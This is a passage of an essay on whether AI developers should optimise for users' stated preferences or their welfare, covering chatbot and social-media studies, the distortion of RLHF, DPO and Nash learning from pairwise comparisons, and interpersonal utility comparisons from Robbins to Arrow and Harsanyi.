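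Engagement-driven companies pay most attention to how long people spend with a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. People who chose to spend longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and kind of topic, not the amount of time, so loneliness may have caused the longer use, as when someone having a bad month turns to the chatbot more. Either way, long sessions are poor evidence that people are doing well.

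### Engagement and the price of leaving Facebook

Research on the difference between what people click on and what they say they want goes back further for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts to show. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them. In early 2023 they collected posts from the personalized feeds of 806 users and compared them with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The users rated posts from both sets without being told which was which.

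In an audit by Milli and colleagues, 62% of the political posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's political posts made readers feel worse about the other political side, and readers did not prefer them to the chronological ones. Across posts of all kinds, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The audit therefore compares the preferences people show through engagement with those they state on reflection, and it measures welfare only through their immediate feelings. Re-ranking the posts by what users said they wanted made hostile posts less common, but the remaining posts leaned more towards the user's own side.

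Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues measured welfare and preferences in the same people in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Users had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers drew an offer at random and paid it only if it was at least as high as the price the user had named. The median price was about $100.

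The researchers then focused on 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102, and paid a random group of them to stay off. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. If people cared only about their own well-being and predicted it correctly, they wouldn't demand $100 for a month that made them slightly happier. Some of them probably mispredicted or were acting out of habit. But they may also have valued following the news or being reachable by relatives, which a question about happiness wouldn't measure. The experiment also doesn't show how the people who asked for the most money would have fared.

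None of these experiments tests adaptation to poor circumstances, since a few weeks of random assignment cannot reproduce years of hardship. The case for taking such adaptation seriously in AI rests on an analogy with research on poverty.

### Informed preferences as a repair

Defenders of preferences can accept nearly all of this evidence. They can reply that a developer should ask what people want once they know the consequences and have had time to think, rather than rely on a thumbs-up after one conversation. This reply keeps Mill's point that outsiders are poor judges of other people's lives.

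Better questions would remove part of the gap between stated preferences and how people fare. Users did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful, and Twitter's users did not say they wanted the angry posts. In the Facebook experiment, people who had spent a month away asked for less money to stay off for another month, as one would expect if they had learned from the experience. But they still asked to be paid, and most of the people who had tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots side by side still didn't pick the neutral or the challenging one.

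The repair also requires someone to decide what counts as informed. A user may choose a neutral chatbot over a flattering one if she is told that people with the flattering one became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but she may not if she is told that they saw their friends just as often, although both statements are true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of consulting a ready-made ranking. If so, there may be no single preference that full information would uncover.

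People's behaviour alone can't show which of their choices are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring a person's goals and errors at the same time. The same behaviour fits someone who pursues her goals fairly well and someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them disastrously. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd second reading. To call the student's late-night session a lapse, a developer has to assume something about what the student really wants.

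The developer can avoid making that assumption by letting the student set a limit in the afternoon and having the chatbot enforce it at night. The developer then needs only a rule that the earlier choice overrides the later one, rather than a theory of the good life. This suits problems of self-control, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped hoping for anything better. Group discussion might help such a person. Li describes research in which people from disadvantaged groups in the US discussed rules for AI and arrived at different rules from the developers'. This shows that such groups have demands that developers miss, although it doesn't show that the discussion raised hopes that people had lowered to fit their circumstances.

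Stated preferences are hardest to correct when the system itself has changed them. A user who wants more AI companionship after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot knows more about what it is like than she did at the start, but the chatbot has also shaped her judgement. Her earlier preference was free of the chatbot's influence but less informed. A developer could ask whether she approves of how her wants have changed. This test works if she regrets the change, but if she approves, her approval may be another effect of the chatbot.

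If a developer solves these problems, the repaired criterion may still differ from a welfare criterion, depending on which preferences it excludes. If "informed" only means knowing the facts, the two can differ, because the grandmother knows what the childcare will do to her back and still wants to do it. If the developer also excludes preferences that come from habit, hardship or manipulation, on the grounds that they leave people badly off, the developer is already using a welfare criterion to decide which preferences count. A desire theorist will not mind, since she thinks informed preferences and welfare largely coincide. But an outsider can no longer check the result just by recounting clicks.

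The repair also does not resolve the conflict in the running example, because a vote among ten fully informed people would still not measure how strongly each of them feels.

### How far to trust measures of welfare

Welfare measures have comparable faults, starting with noise. People's answers about their own well-being vary with mood, sleep and the wording of the question. Suppose two readings from the same person a month apart have a correlation of 0.7 when nothing in her life has really changed. The difference between the readings then has a standard deviation of

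$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.7)} \approx 0.77$$

in units of the ordinary spread between people. A real loss of 0.2, the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, is about a quarter of that. In a trial with 500 people in each group, the noise mostly averages out and the researchers would probably detect the loss. For one person it would be invisible. This is a serious problem for harm floors, which promise a minimum to each individual, unless the harm in question is large or the developer takes many readings.

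People's standards can also shift. Someone who has adapted to hardship may report being content with it, so adaptation distorts reports of well-being as well as preferences. Standards can also rise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattering chatbots may have raised users' standards for their friends by offering effortless understanding. For a hedonist, the resulting dissatisfaction is a loss whatever its cause. A list theorist who counts friendship itself as a good might conclude that users have lost nothing yet, since they spent as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them.

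The same people can do better on one scale and worse on another. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. To say which group fared better, someone has to decide how much loneliness matters compared with dependence.

Reports of benefit need the same caution as reports of harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reach opposite conclusions, the first about Character.AI and the second about a well-being app called Flourish. The Flourish trial found improvements relative to people on a waiting list, and 58% of the users who described the app in their own words mentioned better overall well-being. But people who receive an app that promises to help them may report feeling better even if the app itself has no effect.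 The researchers recommend that later trials compare Flourish with another activity.

The Character.AI researchers looked for slower effects by surveying the same users about a year apart. They found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for dropouts depends on assumptions about why people left. A developer who waits longer to measure well-being can detect effects that appear late, but will have data from fewer users.

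Whoever chooses the measure can also replace the user's view of what is good with their own. Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as the better outcome, which is reasonable for most quarrels. But a chatbot trained to maximise that willingness would also push a woman to apologise to an abusive relative she was right to cut off. One safeguard is to ask people at the outset what they hope to change in their lives, and to check months later whether it has changed. A man who wants to make up with his brother would then count as worse off if the chatbot talked him out of phoning. Apologising less would not be counted against a woman who wants to stop apologising for everything.

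## Whether choices reveal enough to raise average welfare

Suppose people know what is good for them, and welfare is the satisfaction of their preferences. A developer who wants to raise average welfare still needs to know how much people prefer one response to another, and a click shows only which one they prefer.

Voting theorists measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and 2 means it may deliver only half of what was achievable. The ratio needs a zero point, so we put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, dividing by 4 gives each of the 6 a utility of 0.25 from A and 0 from B, and each of the 4 a utility of 0 from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.15 under A and 0.4 under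 B, so a developer who follows the vote falls short of the best average by a factor of about 2.7.

The loss can be much larger. If the 6 gained only 0.01 each from A, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but B would raise average welfare about 67 times as much as A. Ignoring the vote is no safer. If the 6 gained 1 each from A and the 4 gained only 0.01 each from B, A would raise average welfare 150 times as much as B. When people always click on the response they prefer, all of these populations produce the same data. Choosing a response at random limits the loss when there are only two. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) cites earlier results showing that the unavoidable loss from such data grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

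### What inconsistent answers reveal

Real people sometimes contradict themselves, and under the Bradley–Terry model they do so more often when they care less about which option they get. Their contradictions therefore give some information about the intensity of their preferences. The table shows what happens in the running example as choice precision rises, with utilities back on their original scale.

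| Choice precision | Majority member picks A | Minority member picks A | Pooled share for A | Learned reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40.1% | 47.6% | B |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.8% | 44.6% | B |
| 1.6 | 83.2% | 0.2% | 50.0% | neither |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0% | 57.2% | A |
| 10 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | A |

At precision 1, the pooled share choosing A is 0.6σ(1) + 0.4σ(−4), or about 44.6%, so ordinary reward learning picks the other response, which has higher average welfare. At precision 3, the same people with the same utilities choose A 57.2% of the time, so the reward favours A.

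This happens because the choice function is steep near zero and then flattens out. At precision 1, a preference of 1 unit moves a person 23 points away from a coin flip, and a preference of 4 units moves them 48 points. Each member of the minority therefore cares four times as much but counts only about twice as much. The minority still wins, because 4 people outweigh 6 if each of them counts more than 1.5 times as much. At precision 3, the two preferences move people 45 and 50 points, so each member of the minority counts only 1.1 times as much and the minority loses.

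However strong a person's preference, their chance of choosing an option can differ from a coin flip by at most 50 percentage points. Once precision passes ln 5 (about 1.61), the majority's clicks alone give A more than half of the total, so A wins whether the minority stands to lose 4 units or 4,000. With a 70–30 split, the majority's clicks would already be enough at precision 1.

A developer who pays annotators to answer more carefully may therefore raise their precision and so lose the information that favoured B. Only mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise reveal anything about how strongly people feel. If everyone misclicked 5% of the time regardless of how much they cared, A's share would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%.

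Even with the right kind of mistakes, unlimited data and a known precision, the pooled share doesn't determine which response is better. In another population, also with precision 1, 1 person in 10 prefers A by 10 units and the other 9 prefer B by about 0.47 units. A's share is again 44.6%, but A's average welfare is now about 0.58 higher than B's. Halpern and colleagues explain that pairs of populations like this exist unless the choice function is a straight line, in which case the pooled share would depend only on the average difference in utility.

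### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average welfare a developer can lose in this way. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same precision β for everyone. Using the same range and precision for everyone already amounts to a comparison between people. To convert the table to this scale, divide its utilities by four and multiply its precisions by four.

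If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when it is large. As an illustration, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people choose their least preferred response over their most preferred one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34, so the best possible method guarantees about 43% of the achievable welfare.

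The proof uses an example with one good response among many mediocre ones. With β = 4.6, let 1 person in 10 get a utility of 1 from the good response and 0 from all the others. The other 9 get 0 from the good response and about 0.048 from each of the rest. The weak preferences of the 9 lie on the steep part of the curve and the strong preference of the tenth person lies on the flat part, and the two cancel out exactly. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the developer can only guess which response is the good one, even though its average utility is 0.1 and that of each of the others is about 0.043.

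Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. The argument compares the curve with straight lines. Let $W(x)$ be the average utility of response $x$, let $L = \tfrac14$, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Multiplied by β, these are the slope of the curve at zero and its average slope up to the largest possible difference. Because the curve bends downwards, any two responses satisfy

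$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,W(x) - \ell\,W(y)\big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility (the best policy). With the Nash policy as $x$ and the best policy as $y$, the left side is therefore at least zero, so $L\,W(\text{Nash}) \ge \ell\,W(\text{best})$. The best policy's average utility is then at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above. If the curve were straight, $L$ and $\ell$ would be equal, and the Nash policy would have the same average utility as the best policy.

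RLHF does worse, and its guarantee depends on how it handles the penalty for drifting from the original model. Gölz and colleagues represent this penalty as a fixed limit on how far the trained model may move.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

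These figures describe large values of β. The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model can give. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses, R, S and T. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from T, 0.1 from R and 0 from S, but 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from S and 0 from the others. Against T, R wins about 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and S wins about 2.5, because the few people who prefer S almost always choose it. If almost all the data consists of comparisons with T, S gets a higher reward than R. Suppose also that the original model almost never gives T, and the limit on drift leaves only R and S to choose freely between. RLHF then chooses S, although R's average utility is about 500 times as high. Nash learning compares R and S directly and chooses R.

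The same reward-fitting method ranks chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because RLHF's loss can be unbounded when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other.

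### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A distortion bound is a guarantee for the worst-case population, and the populations in these proofs are carefully balanced. In the example with R, S and T, T has to be about 21,000 times as common in the comparison data as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the data matches what the original model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, addresses the exponential result by analysing RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit how extreme a score can be. It concentrates on the mismatch between the training data and the original model's outputs, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

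The measured welfare loss from learning from choices can be modest. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, trained on one simulated comparison per person, and measured welfare from the ratings of held-out participants. For the group of drinkers it served worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, which means the group got about 78% of the welfare that the best single mixture of coffees would have given it. A group's favourite is easier to miss among the countless responses a chatbot can give than among four coffees, so the figure may not carry over to chatbots.

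The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose each of the 6 gets 0.625 from A and 0.5 from B, and each of the 4 gets 0.5 from A and 1 from B. The minority still cares four times as much, and with β doubled, everyone would click exactly as before. But average utility is 0.575 under A and 0.7 under B, so B's average is only 1.2 times A's, instead of 2.7 times. A low distortion may therefore mean only that every response is fairly good.

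### Recovering the average from many people's answers

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a population with several types of user, each with its own rewards. Comparisons can reveal differences in reward between responses but not the level of anyone's reward, so the researchers rule out the egalitarian and Nash rules for combining rewards. That leaves weighted averages, of which the equal-weighted one is the natural choice. They then prove that no method can reliably learn even the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

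Most of their results concern direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Like RLHF, it ranks responses by their Borda scores. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third have the opposite preference, and a third value medium summaries at 1 and the other two at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1.0, against 1.33 for both long and short), but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, so DPO favours them, as would Nash learning.

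Shirali and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which options people compare. They took 1,519 survey questions from the US pollster Pew Research Center and estimated how much different groups valued each answer. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the top answer by Borda count was no political group's favourite, whereas "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so the results show that the problem arises with realistic opinions but not how often it affects chatbots.

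Their first repair requires two answers from the same person. If everyone in the running example had identical preferences and chose A 44.6% of the time at precision 1, about 20% of people asked twice would choose A both times. The actual figure is about 32%, because people who choose A once tend to prefer it. The excess shows how much people disagree, and DPO can correct for it. In this example, the correction raises B's estimated advantage from 0.22 to about 0.45, still well below the true 1.0. The formula is only an approximation, and Shirali and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerating the correction brought the trained model closer to the ideal.

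The second repair is exact but needs far more information. The developer puts every question to one representative of each type and keeps only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are the product of the representatives' individual odds, which is $e$ raised to the sum of their utility differences. In the running example, three representatives of the majority and two of the minority give a sum of 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −5 at precision 1, so unanimous answers favour B by about 148 to 1. At precision 3 they favour B even more heavily, although pooled answers favour A.

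The five representatives agree on only about 1 question in 53 at precision 1, and 1 in 9,400 at precision 3. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, direct methods like DPO can be sure of finding the best policy only if they discard every question on which the types disagree. The practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more training and storage.

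The researchers tested the method of unanimous answers on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three types of simulated user who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they kept redrawing the users' answers to each question until all three agreed, so the test did not measure the method's main drawback.

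### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, learn more from anonymous data by assuming that preferences are symmetric around the average, so for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two responses have the same average utility, these deviations cancel out and the vote is 50–50. Otherwise, the response with the higher average utility wins.

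Ordinary reward learning can still go wrong under this assumption, because it tries to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. Aouad and colleagues show that for linear rewards and normally distributed features, the usual method weights each person by the variance of their choices, so people with strong, consistent preferences get less weight than people who hesitate. This weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so a person's influence levels off as their preference gets stronger. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the strongest preferences have no influence.

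The sign estimator chooses the reward that ranks as many compared pairs as possible the way people did, ignoring how far apart the two rewards in each pair are. With a linear reward, it recovers the direction of the average preference vector (how much people value detail relative to warmth, for example) but not its length. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons. Finding the exact optimum can take too much computation to be practical, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth approximation and gradually sharpen it during training.

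They tested it on 200 "digital twins" of real people. GPT-4o mini predicted each person's preferences from their answers to about 500 interview questions, and the twins judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the estimated and true average preference vectors was 41°, compared with 63° for the usual method. The estimate disagreed with the true average about which answer was better 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the usual method. The researchers hadn't imposed symmetry on the twins, which suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. However, the "true" preferences are a language model's predictions and may be more alike than those of the people it imitates.

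The running example violates the assumption badly. The average preference is −1, so the majority deviates from it by +2 and the minority by −3. With only two responses, the sign estimator follows the pooled majority, so at precision 3 it picks A. The estimator is a good replacement for the usual method when people differ in many small ways, but it does not protect a small group with an unusually strong preference, which is the case that worries welfarists most.

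### Knowing who gave which answer

Even a little information about who answered helps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in a population, under some conditions on how responses and preferences vary. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also be enough, and the time someone takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is.

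Once people answer more than one question, the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues no longer covers every method. It still covers RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that avoids responses that lose a majority vote to every alternative. To escape the bound, a developer must be willing to give such a response when the links between people's answers show that it does more good. In the running example, B is such a response at precision 3.

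With enough answers from each person, a developer can estimate everyone's utilities separately, up to a constant, and in theory the loss disappears. The number of answers needed depends on precision. At precision 1, a member of the minority picks A about twice in 100 tries, so a few hundred answers give a usable estimate of how strongly she prefers B. At precision 3, she would pick A about 6 times in a million. If she picks B 100 times out of 100, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that she prefers B by more than about 1.2 units. B is the better response only if the minority's preference exceeds 1.5 units, and establishing that would take about 270 answers in a row for B from the same person to the same question.

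Closer choices are more informative. Suppose A is franker than B, and the value of frankness to each person is proportional to its amount. The developer could ask about two responses that differ a tenth as much in frankness. At precision 3, a member of the majority would choose the franker one about 57% of the time and a member of the minority about 23% of the time, so the developer could infer that the minority cares four times as much. Even the pooled choices would correctly favour B, because only 44% would be for the franker response. Close choices keep everyone on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve relating welfare differences to choice probabilities, but conclusions about A and B are only as reliable as the assumption of proportionality.

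Using people's group memberships requires less data than tracking individuals. Brodkey and colleagues give a method that needs only one comparison and the group memberships of each person, and lets the model answer different groups differently. With enough data, it achieves the β/2 bound for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap, and comes close to the best possible welfare in groups whose members share a favourite response. On the coffee ratings, it reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method suits responses that affect only the recipient. For a decision that affects everybody, a developer can still use group labels to estimate each group's preferences before averaging them, if the members of each group are alike. Linking each person's answers would still help if the developer knew only people's ages and every age group had the same 60–40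 split, but the group labels would not.

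## What each criterion assumes about comparing people

Suppose a developer has asked everyone enough questions to know their utilities as exactly as choices allow. To conclude that B is better on average in the running example, the developer must also assume that a unit of utility is the same size for everyone. People's choices can't establish this, because each person chooses only between her own options. If the developer multiplied all of one person's utilities by 10, the new numbers would still describe the same preferences.

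### Robbins's objection and the replies

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against comparing satisfaction between people. In the early 20th century, some economists argued that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound matters more to a poor person. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted that a person can rank her own options and that her choices are evidence of the ranking. But if two people each insist that they would get more from the same pound, he thought no observation could settle who was right. Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins considered these comparisons purely normative, with no scientific content.

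Robbins didn't want governments to stop comparing people's utility. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he wrote that his disagreement with a fellow economist had very slender practical implications. He thought political calculations should usually treat people as if they were equal, but as a moral assumption rather than a finding. Even Mises Wire, an outlet of the Austrian school of economics, which rejects such comparisons altogether, acknowledges that Robbins did not call them meaningless. By his standard, a developer may decide that the 4 should outweigh the 6 but may not present that decision as a measurement.

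Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds two arguments in Robbins's essay for keeping ethics out of economics. One, from Max Weber, is that a science can study the means to an end without endorsing the end. The other is David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin replies that neither supports a conclusion as strong as Robbins's. The two arguments also do little to exclude comparisons between people, because "her pain is worse than his" is a factual claim, even if it is hard to test.

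Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, treated the difficulty as a lack of information. If two people have the same injury and similar histories and behave alike, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one is in ten times as much pain. Where people differ, psychology might explain how their bodies and upbringing affect what they feel. The more an observer knows about these effects, the less the comparison depends on personal judgement. This reply is strongest for people who resemble each other, but the two groups in the running example may differ in ways that nobody yet understands.

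Pivato adds that people already compare different minds when they plan their own lives. Someone deciding whether to take an antidepressant has to ask how well off she would be with somewhat different desires. A sceptic could answer that memory and anticipation connect her to her future self but not to a stranger. Still, if she can compare selves who want different things, differing desires alone don't make comparison impossible.

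Sen replied that many decisions require only rough comparisons. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose 500,000 Romans lost 1 unit each and Nero gained 10. His gain would outweigh their losses only if one of his units were worth more than 50,000 of theirs, and rejecting that doesn't require a precise scale.

Many economists nevertheless tried to do without comparisons. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare*, describes how they limited themselves in the 1930s and 1940s to Pareto efficiency, which favours a change if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Pareto efficiency does not rank A against B, since each response leaves somebody worse off than the other would. Manski cites John Chipman and James Moore, who concluded in 1978 that the project had failed in its aim of giving policy advice without value judgements.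 He also cites Clifford Hildreth's earlier point that anyone who wants to go beyond Pareto efficiency must make some comparisons and can only choose which ones.

### Which rescalings change a verdict

Sen also developed a way to find out exactly what each rule assumes. Let $u_i$ be person $i$'s utilities, and replace them with

$$a_i + k_i u_i, \qquad k_i > 0.$$

The constant $a_i$ shifts the person's scale and the multiplier $k_i$ stretches it. Neither changes any of her choices, including her choices between gambles. If a rule's result changes when we rescale people's utilities in a way consistent with the evidence, the result depends on an assumption about how those people compare.

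Comparing units across people means comparing how much they gain or lose. This requires multiplying everyone's scale by the same number in any rescaling, but a different amount can still be added to each person's scale. Comparing levels means comparing how well off people are, and adding different amounts to their scales could change who ranks higher. Someone may be able to make either comparison without the other. For example, a doctor may know which of two patients would gain more from a hearing aid without knowing whose life is going better.

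| Rule | What it uses | Changes that leave its verdict alone | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Rankings of two options | Any change that preserves each person's own ranking | No comparison |
| Borda count | Rankings of all the options | Any change that preserves each person's own ranking | No comparison |
| Sum | Differences in utility | One multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Comparable units |
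| Lowest value | Levels of utility | One order-preserving change applied to everyone | Comparable levels |
| Product of gains | Gains over a baseline | Separate multipliers and constants, if the baseline moves too | A baseline, but no common unit |

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a similar classification for AI systems that bargain for different companies. In one of their games, two players must choose the same deal or get nothing. The first deal is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the second is worth 2 to each. To test the rules, we can multiply player 2's utilities by 3, which doesn't change what that player would choose.

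| Rule | Original utilities | Player 2's utilities times 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | First deal, 5 to 4 | Second deal, 8 to 7 |
| Lowest value | Second deal, 2 to 1 | First deal, 3 to 2 |
| Product of gains | Tie, 4 to 4 | Tie, 12 to 12 |

Rescaling reverses how the two deals rank by sum and by lowest value. It can't reverse their ranking by product, because it multiplies both products by the same number. The players can get a higher product by tossing a coin between the deals, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5. The coin toss still has a higher product than either deal after the rescaling.

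In the running example, the product of gains leads to a familiar model. Let the baseline be each person's less preferred response. If the model gives A with probability $p$, each of the 6 gains $p$ over the baseline and each of the 4 gains $4(1-p)$. The product over all ten people is

$$p^6 \times \big(4(1-p)\big)^4 = 256\,p^6(1-p)^4,$$

which is largest at $p = 0.6$. This is the model that follows the shares of votes. The strength of the minority's preference only affects the 256 at the front, so the best $p$ would be the same if each of them stood to lose 4,000 units.

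But the result depends on the baseline. If gains are measured from a coin flip instead, only the coin flip leaves nobody below the baseline, as with a harm floor of zero. A designer who uses the product therefore has to justify the baseline, though not a common unit.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society while meeting four conditions:

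- It produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. One proof looks for groups that are decisive, meaning that society adopts any preference the whole group shares. The population as a whole is decisive by the second condition. Now take any decisive group with at least two members, split it in two, and suppose people rank three options as follows:

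| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, y, z |
| Second part of the group | z, x, y |
| Everyone else | y, z, x |

The whole group prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y. If society also ranks x above z, it agrees with the first part of the group against everybody else. If it doesn't, z is at least level with x and therefore above y, so society agrees with the second part against everybody else. Either way, one part gets its way on one pair even though everyone else disagrees. By independence, it would get its way on that pair whatever people thought of the third option. A similar argument covers every other pair, so that part is decisive too. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

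Sen showed that information about how strongly people feel doesn't solve Arrow's problem if people's utilities remain incomparable. Under independence, a rule that ranks x and y can use only two numbers from each person, her utilities for x and for y. If we can shift and stretch each person's scale separately, a gap of 1 between those numbers can become a gap of 4,000. A rule whose ranking stays the same under every such change can use only the order of the two numbers, so Arrow's problem remains.

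Measuring utilities in comparable units removes the problem. Adding them up gives a consistent ranking that follows any unanimous preference, doesn't depend on third options and isn't dictated by one person. Rules that avoid comparisons must fail at least one of these conditions. The Borda count depends on third options, which is why adding a clumsier version of B to the running example put B ahead of A. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent ranking, as in the circle of D, E and F. The product of gains compares two options using a third, the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible responses, so a majority vote between A and B is consistent and doesn't depend on other options.

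### How much the running example depends on the unit

Let one unit for a member of the minority be worth $k$ units for a member of the majority. Measured in majority units, the average change in welfare from giving A instead of B is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4k = 0.6 - 1.6k.$$

B is better only if $k$ exceeds 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The example has so far used −1.0, which is the result for $k = 1$.

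| Value of $k$ | Average change from giving A instead of B | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.2 | A |
| 0.375 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | B |
| 1 | −1.0 | B |
| 2 | −2.6 | B |
| 4 | −5.8 | B |

When $k$ is 0.25, each member of the minority loses as much as each member of the majority gains, so A wins because more people prefer it.

Sen's partial comparability uses a range of values for $k$ when nobody can defend a single one. One response then counts as better only if it wins for every value in the range. If we are confident that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 2, B is better, even though we don't know by how much. If we can only say that $k$ lies between 0.25 and 4, neither response counts as better, because A wins at one end and B at the other. A range with only one value gives a complete ranking of outcomes. If $k$ could be any positive number, only outcomes that nobody opposes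 can win.

Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to tax the very rich to help the very poor or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. In disputes about a chatbot's answers, the gains and losses will often be more evenly balanced. Korinek and Balwit also accept a partial ranking of outcomes, but theirs is incomplete because members of society disagree about what they value, not because the units for comparing people are uncertain.

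Errors in people's scales mostly cancel out in a large population if some people's utilities are too high and others' too low for reasons unrelated to which response they prefer. In the running example, $k$ represents an error that affects one whole group, so consulting more people doesn't reduce it. In the worst case, the minority's scales are too high by some factor and the majority's are too low by the same factor, so the errors compound. B then remains better only if that factor is less than about 1.63, the square root of 1/0.375.

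A deployed model has to give some answer even when it is unclear whether A or B is better. The developer might pick the response with the smaller maximum loss. With $k$ between 0.25 and 4, wrongly choosing B loses at most 0.2 majority units per person and wrongly choosing A loses up to 5.8, so B looks 29 times safer. In minority units, the maximum losses are 0.8 and 1.45, so B looks less than twice as safe. B has the smaller maximum loss in both units, but how much safer it looks depends on the choice of unit, which the developer was trying to avoid.

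### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding utilities up rather than combining them in some other way. They point out that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took this step for granted.

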